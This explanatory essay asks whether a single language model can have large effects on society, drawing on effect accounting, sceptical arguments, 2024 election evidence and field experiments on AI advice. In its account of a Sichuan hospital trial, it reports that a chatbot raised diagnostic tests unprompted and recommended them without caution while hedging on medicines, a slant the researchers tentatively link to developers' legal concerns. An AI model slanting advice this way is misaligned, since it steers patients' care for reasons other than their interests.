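# Can a single language model have large effects on the world? How scale and automated pipelines change the answer

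## What counts as one model, and what counts as a large effect

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, draft documents and write software. Increasingly, people also connect them to tools, so an output can take effect before anyone has read it. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about how much any one of these models can change. Some think a single model is unlikely to reshape society because it produces text, and text changes nothing until a person or a machine acts on it. Others think the same model can have very large effects once hundreds of millions of people use it, or once it runs in automated pipelines where nobody checks each step.

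Researchers already disagreed about this in October 2020, when a group from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed model of its kind. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that one participant doubted the danger of machine-written disinformation, since photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears. Others thought that automation would be much cheaper than training and paying people to write it. Participants generally agreed that it is hard to measure whether such models benefit society. Part of the difficulty is that "a single model" and "a large effect" can each mean several things.

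### How a model produces text

A model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes. Using the model after training is called inference.

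During inference, a language model generates text one token at a time. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the steps. The program turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Some layers fetch information from earlier tokens, and others combine and enrich it. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the text so far is "Michael Jordan plays", the token "basketball" should get a high probability. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the same weights again. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 random draws, so the same weights can give differently worded answers to the same question.

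Running the weights does not use them up. When users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the model was one static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the reply on his blog. We can't count each server as one copy, because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, a single chip can process many conversations in parallel, and successive passes of a single conversation can run in New York, then Texas, then California.

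So it makes more sense to count by sessions. A *model* is one set of trained weights, such as one released version of Claude or GPT, however many copies are running. A *copy* is one running session of the model. An *output* is anything the model produces, such as an answer, a draft, a piece of code or a command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and the product ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An effect of ChatGPT is therefore not necessarily an effect of one model.

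Philosophers have a related dispute about which of these things a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. That may be right about conversation partners, but for effects on the world the weights matter at least as much, because every copy shares them.

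### One answer, one copy, one set of weights

"Can a single model have a large effect?" may be a question about one answer, one running copy, or one set of weights with all its copies. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, gives an everyday example in which the answer depends on which of these is meant. If a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes terribly crowded. Each copy's answer may be word for word the same, and each is harmless on its own. One copy that manages an office's lunch calendar might send forty people, and nobody else in the park would notice. The effect is large only when all the copies of the weights are counted together.

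Multiplying the effect of one answer by a million can give the wrong total, and can even make a harmful effect look beneficial. Critch and Russell illustrate this with an invented story about a chatbot that helps people with stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits. The chatbot then spreads until more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly, and it often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Whole groups of friends get this advice, take it more seriously because the others got it too, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial recruited individuals rather than groups of friends, so its results could be accurate for one user and still miss this effect. The story is fiction and isn't evidence about real chatbots, but it describes a kind of effect that a test of one copy with one user cannot detect.

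Counting copies is not enough to measure a model's effect either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause civilizational disaster, grants that developers can run a trained model again without repeating the training. But it adds that useful work may also need local information, specialised tools and permissions, and that the outputs of parallel copies may not be independent. Independence matters because it affects how errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one case a day and each errs 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, there will be about ten a day, rarely more than twenty. If all the copies meet the same kind of case and fail on it together, there may be no errors on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is ten a day either way, but the difference matters a great deal to whoever has to correct the errors.

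### What makes an effect, and what makes it large

Someone asks a model about a strange mole, is advised to see a doctor, and goes. If they had already booked the appointment, the model changed nothing. A model's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, lists counterfactual impact among the factors that determine how much weight a possible harm deserves, and gives the example of a request for freely available information.

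A model's effect depends on what people would use without it. If one model were removed, most of its users would switch to a rival model or a search engine. The effect of one model can therefore be much smaller than the effect of having language models at all, so evidence about the technology in general does not settle whether a single model has large effects.

The size of an effect depends mostly on four things: how many people it reaches, how severe it is for each of them, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long it lasts. Askell and Carlsmith's list also includes the first three, with reversibility counted as part of severity. All four apply to benefits as well as harms. An effect can be very large on some of these measures and small on others. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell recount, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion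 dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The damage was broad and severe, but people intervened and reversed it. A wrong dose of medicine affects only one person, but the harm can be irreversible.

No formula combines the four measures into one number that everybody would accept. A million people who each lose a minute have lost nearly two years between them, but hardly anyone would call that as bad as one person losing two years of life. Critch and Russell call a harm "societal-scale" when it affects a whole society, or affects individuals and groups in a sufficiently widespread way, but they set no threshold. Anyone who calls an effect "large" should at least say by which measure.

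### The accounting

For the number of people affected, or any other quantity that adds up, the path from output to effect can be written as a product:

effect = number of outputs × exposure × uptake × counterfactual effect per action

In the formula, *exposure* is the average number of people or programs that receive each output. It can exceed one because a single output can reach many readers. *Uptake* is the share of those encounters that lead the person or program to act. The last factor is the average difference each such action makes, compared with what would have happened anyway.

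Public health has used products like this for years. The RE-AIM framework, summarised in *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling*, treats a health programme's impact as a function of five things, including reach (who receives the programme) and effectiveness (what it does for important outcomes). In *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, researchers who introduced a garment for treating shock in Zambian clinics multiplied reach by effectiveness to get an impact score. Political scientists similarly divide persuasion into two steps, since a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) complain that almost all research on persuasion by language models skips the first step.

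Suppose that in one month a model gives 10 million answers that recommend switching to a cheaper electricity tariff. People read 80% of them, or 8 million, and 5% of those readers, or 400,000, switch. Three in four of those who switch would have done so that month anyway, so the model caused 100,000 extra switches.

Changing one factor can greatly reduce the effect. If the electricity companies had already written to their customers, and 9,999 out of every 10,000 switchers would have switched regardless, the effect would fall from 100,000 switches to 40. Raising the output a hundredfold, to a billion answers, would bring it back only to 4,000. If instead somebody posted the 10 million recommendations on a website so obscure that only one in a million found a reader, there would be ten readings and, at 5% uptake, half a switch, before subtracting any switches that would have happened anyway.

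By the same arithmetic, a low rate of uptake can still lead to many actions. If people read a billion answers and acted on one in 10,000, they would take 100,000 actions. So neither the number of answers nor the rate of uptake is enough on its own to show whether a model's effect is large.

Multiplying the shares is meaningful only if each is measured within the group counted by the one before it, so uptake has to be measured among people who encountered the output, and the counterfactual effect among those who acted. The formula also fails if the factors change as the number of outputs grows. In the crowded park, the effect per action gets worse with every visitor, and among the stressed friends, uptake rises as more of them hear the same advice. Such cases require measuring the factors again at the larger scale.

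### Three forms of deployment

A *deployment* is the way a model is used: who or what receives its outputs, how often, and what power the recipient has to act on them. We compare three forms.

In the one-reader case, a person reads an answer and decides what to do. There are few outputs, and exposure is close to one. The size of the effect then depends on uptake and on who the reader is, since a finance minister can do more harm by acting on a bad answer than a holidaymaker can.

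When a model has many readers, the same weights produce the answers they all get, and each person reads and decides separately. The factors for each person may be the same as before, but the number of outputs is enormous, and a slant in the weights recurs in every one.

In the last form, a *pipeline*, one output becomes the input of the next step without a person reading it in between. A model might sort incoming invoices, for instance, while an accounting program books each one under the label it receives. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes businesses that run automated pipelines in which Claude deals with no human user, and it provides for one copy of Claude directing others, sending them instructions and receiving their results. Exposure and uptake are near one in a pipeline because an engineer built the system to use each output without anyone having to be persuaded.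 A check in the software or a limit on what the program may do can still reduce the effect, and so can the counterfactual, if a clerk would have booked the invoices under the same labels.

An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that software carries out its outputs as actions. An agent still has one reader if its user approves every action, but it counts as a pipeline if the user approves none.

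### How to read the experiments

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the model, so a randomised experiment compares groups instead. Researchers randomly assign people to the model or to a comparison condition. In a large enough sample, the groups then differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else. If their average outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the effect of the assignment.

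Chen and colleagues provide a clear example, though with models that are now old. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to one of four conditions: an unrelated video (the placebo), a video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, or a chat in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the same position, presenting itself as a human to one group and as an AI to another. Participants then rated three immigration policies on five-point scales. Compared with the placebo, the chats raised average support by 0.363 points (standard error 0.027), so the true figure probably lies between about 0.31 and 0.42. Five weeks later, among the roughly two-thirds who answered again, the effect was 0.206 points, more than half its original size.

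The teacher's video did about as well, with an effect of 0.349 points at first and 0.196 after five weeks, and the researchers could not distinguish its effect from the chatbot's. The chatbot's effect on each participant is therefore 0.363 points if a campaign would otherwise have done nothing, but close to zero if it would otherwise have shown the video.

Results come in several units. Chen and colleagues also report that support for the lower fees rose by about 13 *percentage points*. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 53% would be 13 percentage points.

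In many experiments, researchers can only offer people a model, and some people never use it. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the average effect of the offer, counting those who ignored it. Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to 1,000 randomly chosen people, 400 use it, and support for some policy ends up two percentage points higher among the 1,000 than in an equal group that got no offer. The intent-to-treat effect is two points. If the offer had no effect on the 600 who ignored it, the average effect on users was 2 ÷ 0.4, or five points. Comparing the 400 users directly with everyone else could mislead, because people who choose to use a chatbot may have differed from the start. The intent-to-treat effect already includes people who never used the chatbot, so multiplying it by exposure would count them twice. By contrast, an experiment that has every participant use the chatbot sets exposure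 to one, so it doesn't measure how many people would have used it on their own.

Studies use different scales, so a shift of 0.36 on a five-point scale is hard to compare with a shift of 7.5 on a hundred-point one. Researchers therefore often divide the shift by the *standard deviation*, the typical spread of answers in the group. If the spread is 1.2 points on the short scale and 25 on the long one, both shifts equal 0.3 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it, while a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move them above about 54%. A weakness of this unit is that the same shift in opinion gives a larger number in a group whose members nearly all agree, because the spread is small.

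## The argument that one model is unlikely to reshape society

People who doubt that one model can reshape society usually rely on some mix of four premises:

1. An output does nothing until somebody acts on it.
2. People are hard to move, so most of those who read an output carry on as before.
3. Without this model, a rival would have said much the same thing.
4. Institutions adopt new technology slowly and correct mistakes along the way.

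Each premise, if true, reduces at least one factor in the formula for an effect. Because the factors are multiplied, a sceptic can still be right that a particular deployment will have little effect even if three of the premises are false.

The writers who defend these premises mostly discuss AI in general, or generative AI in elections, rather than one set of weights.

### An output does nothing on its own

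Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, write that information on its own "has no causal power". Before a false story can affect an election, people have to see it, and their attention is limited. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describing a long causal chain between an advance in AI capabilities and any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so individuals, companies and governments get many chances to intervene.

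All this is true, but it doesn't yet show that a model's effects are small. A court judgment is also only text, and a bad one can ruin somebody because bailiffs, banks and employers routinely act on it. The effect of a model's output depends on whether the recipient is free to ignore it, and often does.

An accounting program that books every invoice under the label a model gives it has no such freedom. A person decided to build that pipeline, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the decision a chance to intervene. But that one decision covers every later invoice, including kinds that nobody had in mind at the time.

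### People are hard to move

Political campaigns are a good test of mass persuasion because so much money goes into them, more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle. Simon and Altay collect studies of what such spending achieves, and the effects are small. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

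The experiment that most challenges arguments from scale is by Aggarwal and colleagues, who showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, or about 1.3 billion ads in all. The sample was large enough to detect an effect on turnout, but the effect was much smaller than pundits tend to assume. So a billion outputs can have very little effect, even when they reach people, if uptake is low enough. Commercial advertising is not much more effective. Across 751 short-term estimates, a 1% rise in ad spending raised sales by 0.12% on average, with a median of 0.05%.

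Simon and Altay give several reasons for this resistance. Many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life and judge new information through it. They adjust their beliefs only slightly towards what they hear, and correcting a belief often changes nothing else. For example, fact-checks reliably reduce misperceptions but hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. People are also less gullible than others suppose. In a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 participants from 40 countries, people were good at spotting false news and tended to be too sceptical of true news.

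Generative AI may have little effect on political misinformation because the difficulty of producing it was never the main constraint. Political lies were already easy to produce, and a real photograph with a false caption is often good enough. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, so a flood of fabricated articles from unknown websites would go largely unread. Better quality doesn't help much either, since a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. There is also little evidence that tailoring messages to the reader helps. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's targeted messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than its untargeted ones. A campaign also still has to pay to reach each person.

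Simon and Altay accept that persuasion is possible. They acknowledge that conversations with models have changed opinions in experiments, though researchers paid the participants. They also point to cases where nearly everyone updates their beliefs at once. For example, people quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died, because they trust journalists on such matters.

That exception is wider than it may look. Most of the field evidence concerns unsolicited messages, often on questions where people had already taken a side. Somebody who asks a model which form to file wants an answer and usually has no opinion to defend. Simon and Altay's own account suggests that such a person will follow a source they trust. The premise is therefore strong for votes and party loyalties but much weaker for ordinary advice.

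### What happened in the 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and some commentators expected AI to wreck them. Calvet-Bademunt recounts that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him.

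Researchers who looked for larger effects on elections did not find them. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the elections it studied, including those in the UK and France. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), knew of no election that AI-made fakes had decided. Narayanan and Kapoor analysed 78 cases of AI-made political content from a collection by the magazine WIRED. Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn’t Destabilizing Elections* presents their analysis as a sign that fears about AI's effect on elections may be overblown.

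According to a report from Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, most campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and organising events, and many staff didn't know how to do more with it. Simon and Altay, who cite the report, conclude that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

This is good evidence against the predicted catastrophe, but weak evidence about any one language model. Nobody could rerun the elections without AI to measure its effect, and a model could have changed some votes without changing the result. If it moved 0.5% of the voters in a district that one party won by ten points, the same party would still have won. WIRED's collection could include only content that somebody had recognised as AI-made, so it would miss a slight slant across millions of private chats. The New Hampshire and Taylor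 Swift incidents involved a cloned voice and a generated picture, which tell us little about written answers.

Exposure was also low. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. If that share rises several-fold, researchers will need to measure the effects again. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024, but they warn against mistaking that for stability.

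### A rival would have said much the same

Whether a model is replaceable does not depend on how persuasive it is. Suppose five models each serve 10 million people and give the same bad advice about a tax form, and 10% of users follow it. Five million people file a faulty form. If one model were removed, its 10 million users would move to the other four and get the same advice, and a million of them would still file a faulty form. The counterfactual effect of each model is therefore zero, although the five together caused five million errors.

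The effect disappears completely only if the rivals give the bad advice just as often. If they gave it 95% as often, the one model would cause 50,000 extra errors, and if they never gave it, the model would cause the full million.

One reason to expect similar answers from rival models is that they learn from much the same text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have written and learned, as print and internet search were before it, and that it is a mistake to think of it as an intelligent agent. On their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers.

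Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. It leaves out most of the detail, but a buyer can act on it without understanding how the product is made. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing, though imperfectly, and people can use it to rework that writing on demand. Farrell and Shalizi have since developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), and they still think it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

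Someone can doubt that a single model will reshape society and still accept very ambitious claims about language models as a class. Farrell and colleagues note that print played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They think large models are likely to transform societies too, but leave open whether the change will be as great. Print could transform Europe without any one press being necessary, because if one printer had closed, readers could have bought most of the same books from another.

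The comparison with print is weaker when there are only a few suppliers. Europe had many printers, whereas a handful of companies run the most popular models, and Farrell and colleagues themselves worry about centralised ownership. Their example of central banks may fit better. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability built up until the 2008 crisis. The damage was enormous, even though replacing one central bank with another that watched the same variables would have made no difference.

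Models trained on similar text can still give different answers, because companies train them further on human ratings and decide how each should handle disputed questions. Simon and Altay concede that a company could slant its system for political reasons, though they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts.

### Institutions adopt slowly and correct mistakes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as major as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI, like those two, has to pass through several stages before it changes much, and that each stage limits how fast this can happen.

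Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor with AI inside. This takes time because a capable model is not yet a reliable product. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan points out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Next, early adopters learn what the product is good for, which happens at human speed and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Finally, organisations, laws and norms adapt. Narayanan compares this stage with the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the work around it. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

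The slides also show that many people can use a technology without using it much. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Together, the two ranges imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it, so the overall gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

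Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position since, with qualifications. In the 2025 guide, they admitted that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The abstract for a talk Narayanan gave in May 2026 still describes AI's effects as unfolding "gradually over decades" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct unless a discontinuity occurs, and said that software engineers and AI researchers had been the first to face the need to adapt. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)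 wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, but they now add that institutions need serious reform.

By some measures, people have adopted AI much faster than this picture suggests. Citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, Vale (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing the Internet* that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But Vale measures how long a technology takes to reach mainstream awareness, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such figures. They wrote that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.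 Access to AI has clearly spread fast, but we would need current figures on hours and tasks to know whether organisations are changing as fast, and those in Narayanan's slides are too old to settle the matter for 2026. A forecast about decades is also hard to check after twenty months.

The use of thinking models later rose dramatically, after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chooses a model for the user. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument, because users did not have to learn anything. OpenAI had changed the software behind a chat window they already used. Once people have adopted a product, a new model reaches all of its users at once. So although slow adoption gives society time to prepare for the technology, it does not give society time to prepare for a fault in the next model.

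Companies often replace a model within a year or two. If hospitals and law firms need decades to reorganise around AI, any one model will be in use for only a small part of that time.

Slow change can also add up to a large change, as it did with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this shows AI is continuous with past technologies. Slowness supports the sceptic's argument mainly if institutions use the time to correct mistakes.

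Institutions sometimes do limit the effects of a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law as institutions that tempered the effects of print, but add that such institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision and took sustained effort to build. Slow institutions may also prolong harm, because an organisation that takes thirty years to adopt a good tool may be just as slow to get rid of a bad one.

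### What evidence would defeat each premise

Three of the argument's claims depend on a human reader. The claim that people are hard to persuade does so explicitly, and the other two do so implicitly. Text's inability to act on its own limits its effect only if the recipient can refuse to act on it, and mistakes get corrected only if somebody notices them. The claim that the model is replaceable doesn't depend on a reader, so it applies to a pipeline that processes invoices as much as to a chat.

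| Premise | Does it need a human reader? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An output does nothing until somebody acts on it | Yes, if it is to keep effects small | Deployments in which software acts on nearly every output |
| People are hard to move | Yes | Field experiments in which people who use a model in ordinary life change what they do, and keep to it |
| A rival would have said much the same | No | Rival models that treat the same cases differently, and users who don't switch or compare |
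| Institutions adopt slowly and correct mistakes | Mostly, because somebody has to notice the mistake | Organisations that hand over whole tasks within months, or errors that spread before anyone catches them |

Narayanan and Kapoor have offered a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it did, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that people are hard to persuade. It would not refute the claim that models are replaceable, because several rival models might be equally persuasive. To test replaceability, researchers would have to give the comparison group a rival model.

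In an automated pipeline, people's resistance to persuasion is irrelevant, and the organisation has already adopted the technology. The sceptic therefore has to show either that another model would have made the same errors or that someone will catch them in time.

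## Whether people act on a model's advice

People ask for advice, so the evidence from political campaigns may not carry over to it.

Suppose somebody describes a sore knee to a chatbot. The answer may bring up things the person never asked about, such as a scan, and may favour some options over others. The person can then follow all, some or none of the advice, and a doctor still has to order any scan. The model's influence can weaken at any of these points, and even a strong slant in its answers has no effect if people ignore the advice or doctors refuse the scan. Few studies track advice from the conversation to the care a person receives, but researchers at one Chinese hospital traced it from the chat log to the medical record.

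### Chatbot advice before a doctor's appointment

In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan Province began offering some outpatients a chatbot before their appointments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, report what happened. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested chatbots on immigration policy.)

The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. When a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, a second random draw decided whether the patient would get a link to the chatbot. Patients of unexposed doctors never got one. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, about half of them by patients who got the link. Patients with and without the link saw the same doctors, so a doctor who prescribed freely would raise the figures for both groups. The researchers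 also used 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors to check whether seeing chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

Patients received the link to the chatbot about a day before the visit, on average. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and the screen displayed a reminder that the chatbot did not replace medical advice. Patients used it before 998 (17%) of the 5,828 visits for which the hospital offered it.

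In the chat logs, the chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It added a caution 70% of the time when it mentioned ordinary medicines, 88% for antibiotics and 91% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It also usually brought these subjects up itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies.

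Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to AI developers' legal worries, since a patient might sue over a harmful drug but probably wouldn't sue over an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm as an aim. But the logs can't establish the motive, and there are also ordinary medical reasons to warn people about side effects.

The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction as the advice. They prescribed something at about 87% of visits, and offering the chatbot lowered that rate by 4.6 percentage points. They ordered tests at about 23% of visits, and offering the chatbot raised that rate by 2.7 points. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and of antibiotics by 1.5. Total spending did not change detectably. All these figures come from hospital records, so they do not depend on what patients remember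 or choose to report.

It is unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known for overprescribing, but some of the prescriptions patients didn't get may have been useful, and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

Patients couldn't write their own prescriptions, so they needed a doctor's agreement to act on the advice. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. This difference suggests that doctors weren't ordering tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients, since we would expect the less welcoming doctors to have done that too.

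### From the offer to the actual users

The fall of 4.6 points is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the patients who never opened the link. If an unused link changes nothing, dividing by the 17% who did use the chatbot gives the effect on them:

4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 16 points more tests

These effects are very large. If users would otherwise have got prescriptions at the average rate of 87%, the chatbot cut their rate to about 60%. But the estimates apply only to patients who chose to use it. Those patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and nobody knows whether the others would have responded as strongly.

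The effect did not spread to other patients. Those without the link fared the same whether or not their doctor was exposed, and the gap between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. But exposed doctors saw a chatbot user in only about one visit in twelve, which may be too rarely to change their habits. Doctors who heard the same advice from most of their patients might react differently.

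Some of the effect on the patients themselves may have lasted. When they came back between October and December, those who had the link earlier were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a test, though this result was only marginally significant, and the difference in prescriptions had disappeared.

The control group had no chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different chatbot would have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues therefore sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Replacing the hospital's chatbot with one of these models would probably still have pushed patients towards tests, but the effect on prescriptions could have been quite different.

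### Two models, two pension portfolios

A pension experiment in South Korea comes closer to comparing one model with another. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then could revise that split after seeing an AI recommendation beside it. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products. The other half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, which put 5% there. Both models had worked from the same table of products.

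To measure how much of the advice got through, the researchers drew a line from the conservative recommendation, C, to the aggressive one, A, and worked out how far along it each participant's portfolio, p, lay:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) ÷ |A − C|²

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |A − C|² is A − C multiplied by itself in this way. A portfolio identical to C scores 0 and one identical to A scores 1. The two groups' average scores would have been the same if everybody had ignored the advice, and would have differed by 1 if everybody had copied it. They differed by 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.43.

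Most participants followed the advice partway, which explains that number. After seeing the recommendation, 81% changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and they went about halfway. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.95 by 0.5 gives roughly 0.38.

The advice changed how much risk people took. The aggressive portfolio had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher than the conservative one and was also much more volatile. Between 28% and 40% of such differences carried over into people's final choices. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

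A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference either. The quality of the reasons may matter more than their presence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

The pension balance was hypothetical, but participants could earn a real bonus of up to 30,000 won, based on a simulation of their portfolio's returns. The layout made them more likely to follow the advice, because the recommendation was in the next column, where nobody could overlook it. The models date from spring 2024. Each recommendation was also the most common of 100 answers to the same prompt, and GPT-4o had given its recommended portfolio only 16 times. An ordinary user who asked once would often have got a different portfolio. The 37% figure therefore applies to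 two fixed pieces of advice, and the gap between two models in daily use could be smaller or larger.

### Donations that hardly moved

People can think highly of advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third didn't discuss it with anyone. The final sample of 572 includes the human advisers, so each group had about 140 people making decisions.

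Participants rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations. Yet those who talked to the model gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human adviser and £30.40 for those who received no advice. None of the differences in giving was statistically significant.

The advice may still have had an effect. The group that talked to the model gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more. The researchers calculated that the data favour "no difference" over a difference by only 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence.

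The average also doesn't show how individuals changed. Two people in the AI group cut their planned donations by £73 and £96 after the chat. If advice leads some people to give more and others to give less, the total may barely change even though many people decided differently.

The average may have moved so little because the model suggested smaller donations in conversation than when tested alone. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the chats where it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the person it was talking to. An experimenter who had tested the model only on its own would have expected it to make people far more generous.

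### What people say they did

Most of what we know about whether people follow advice outside the laboratory comes from asking them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

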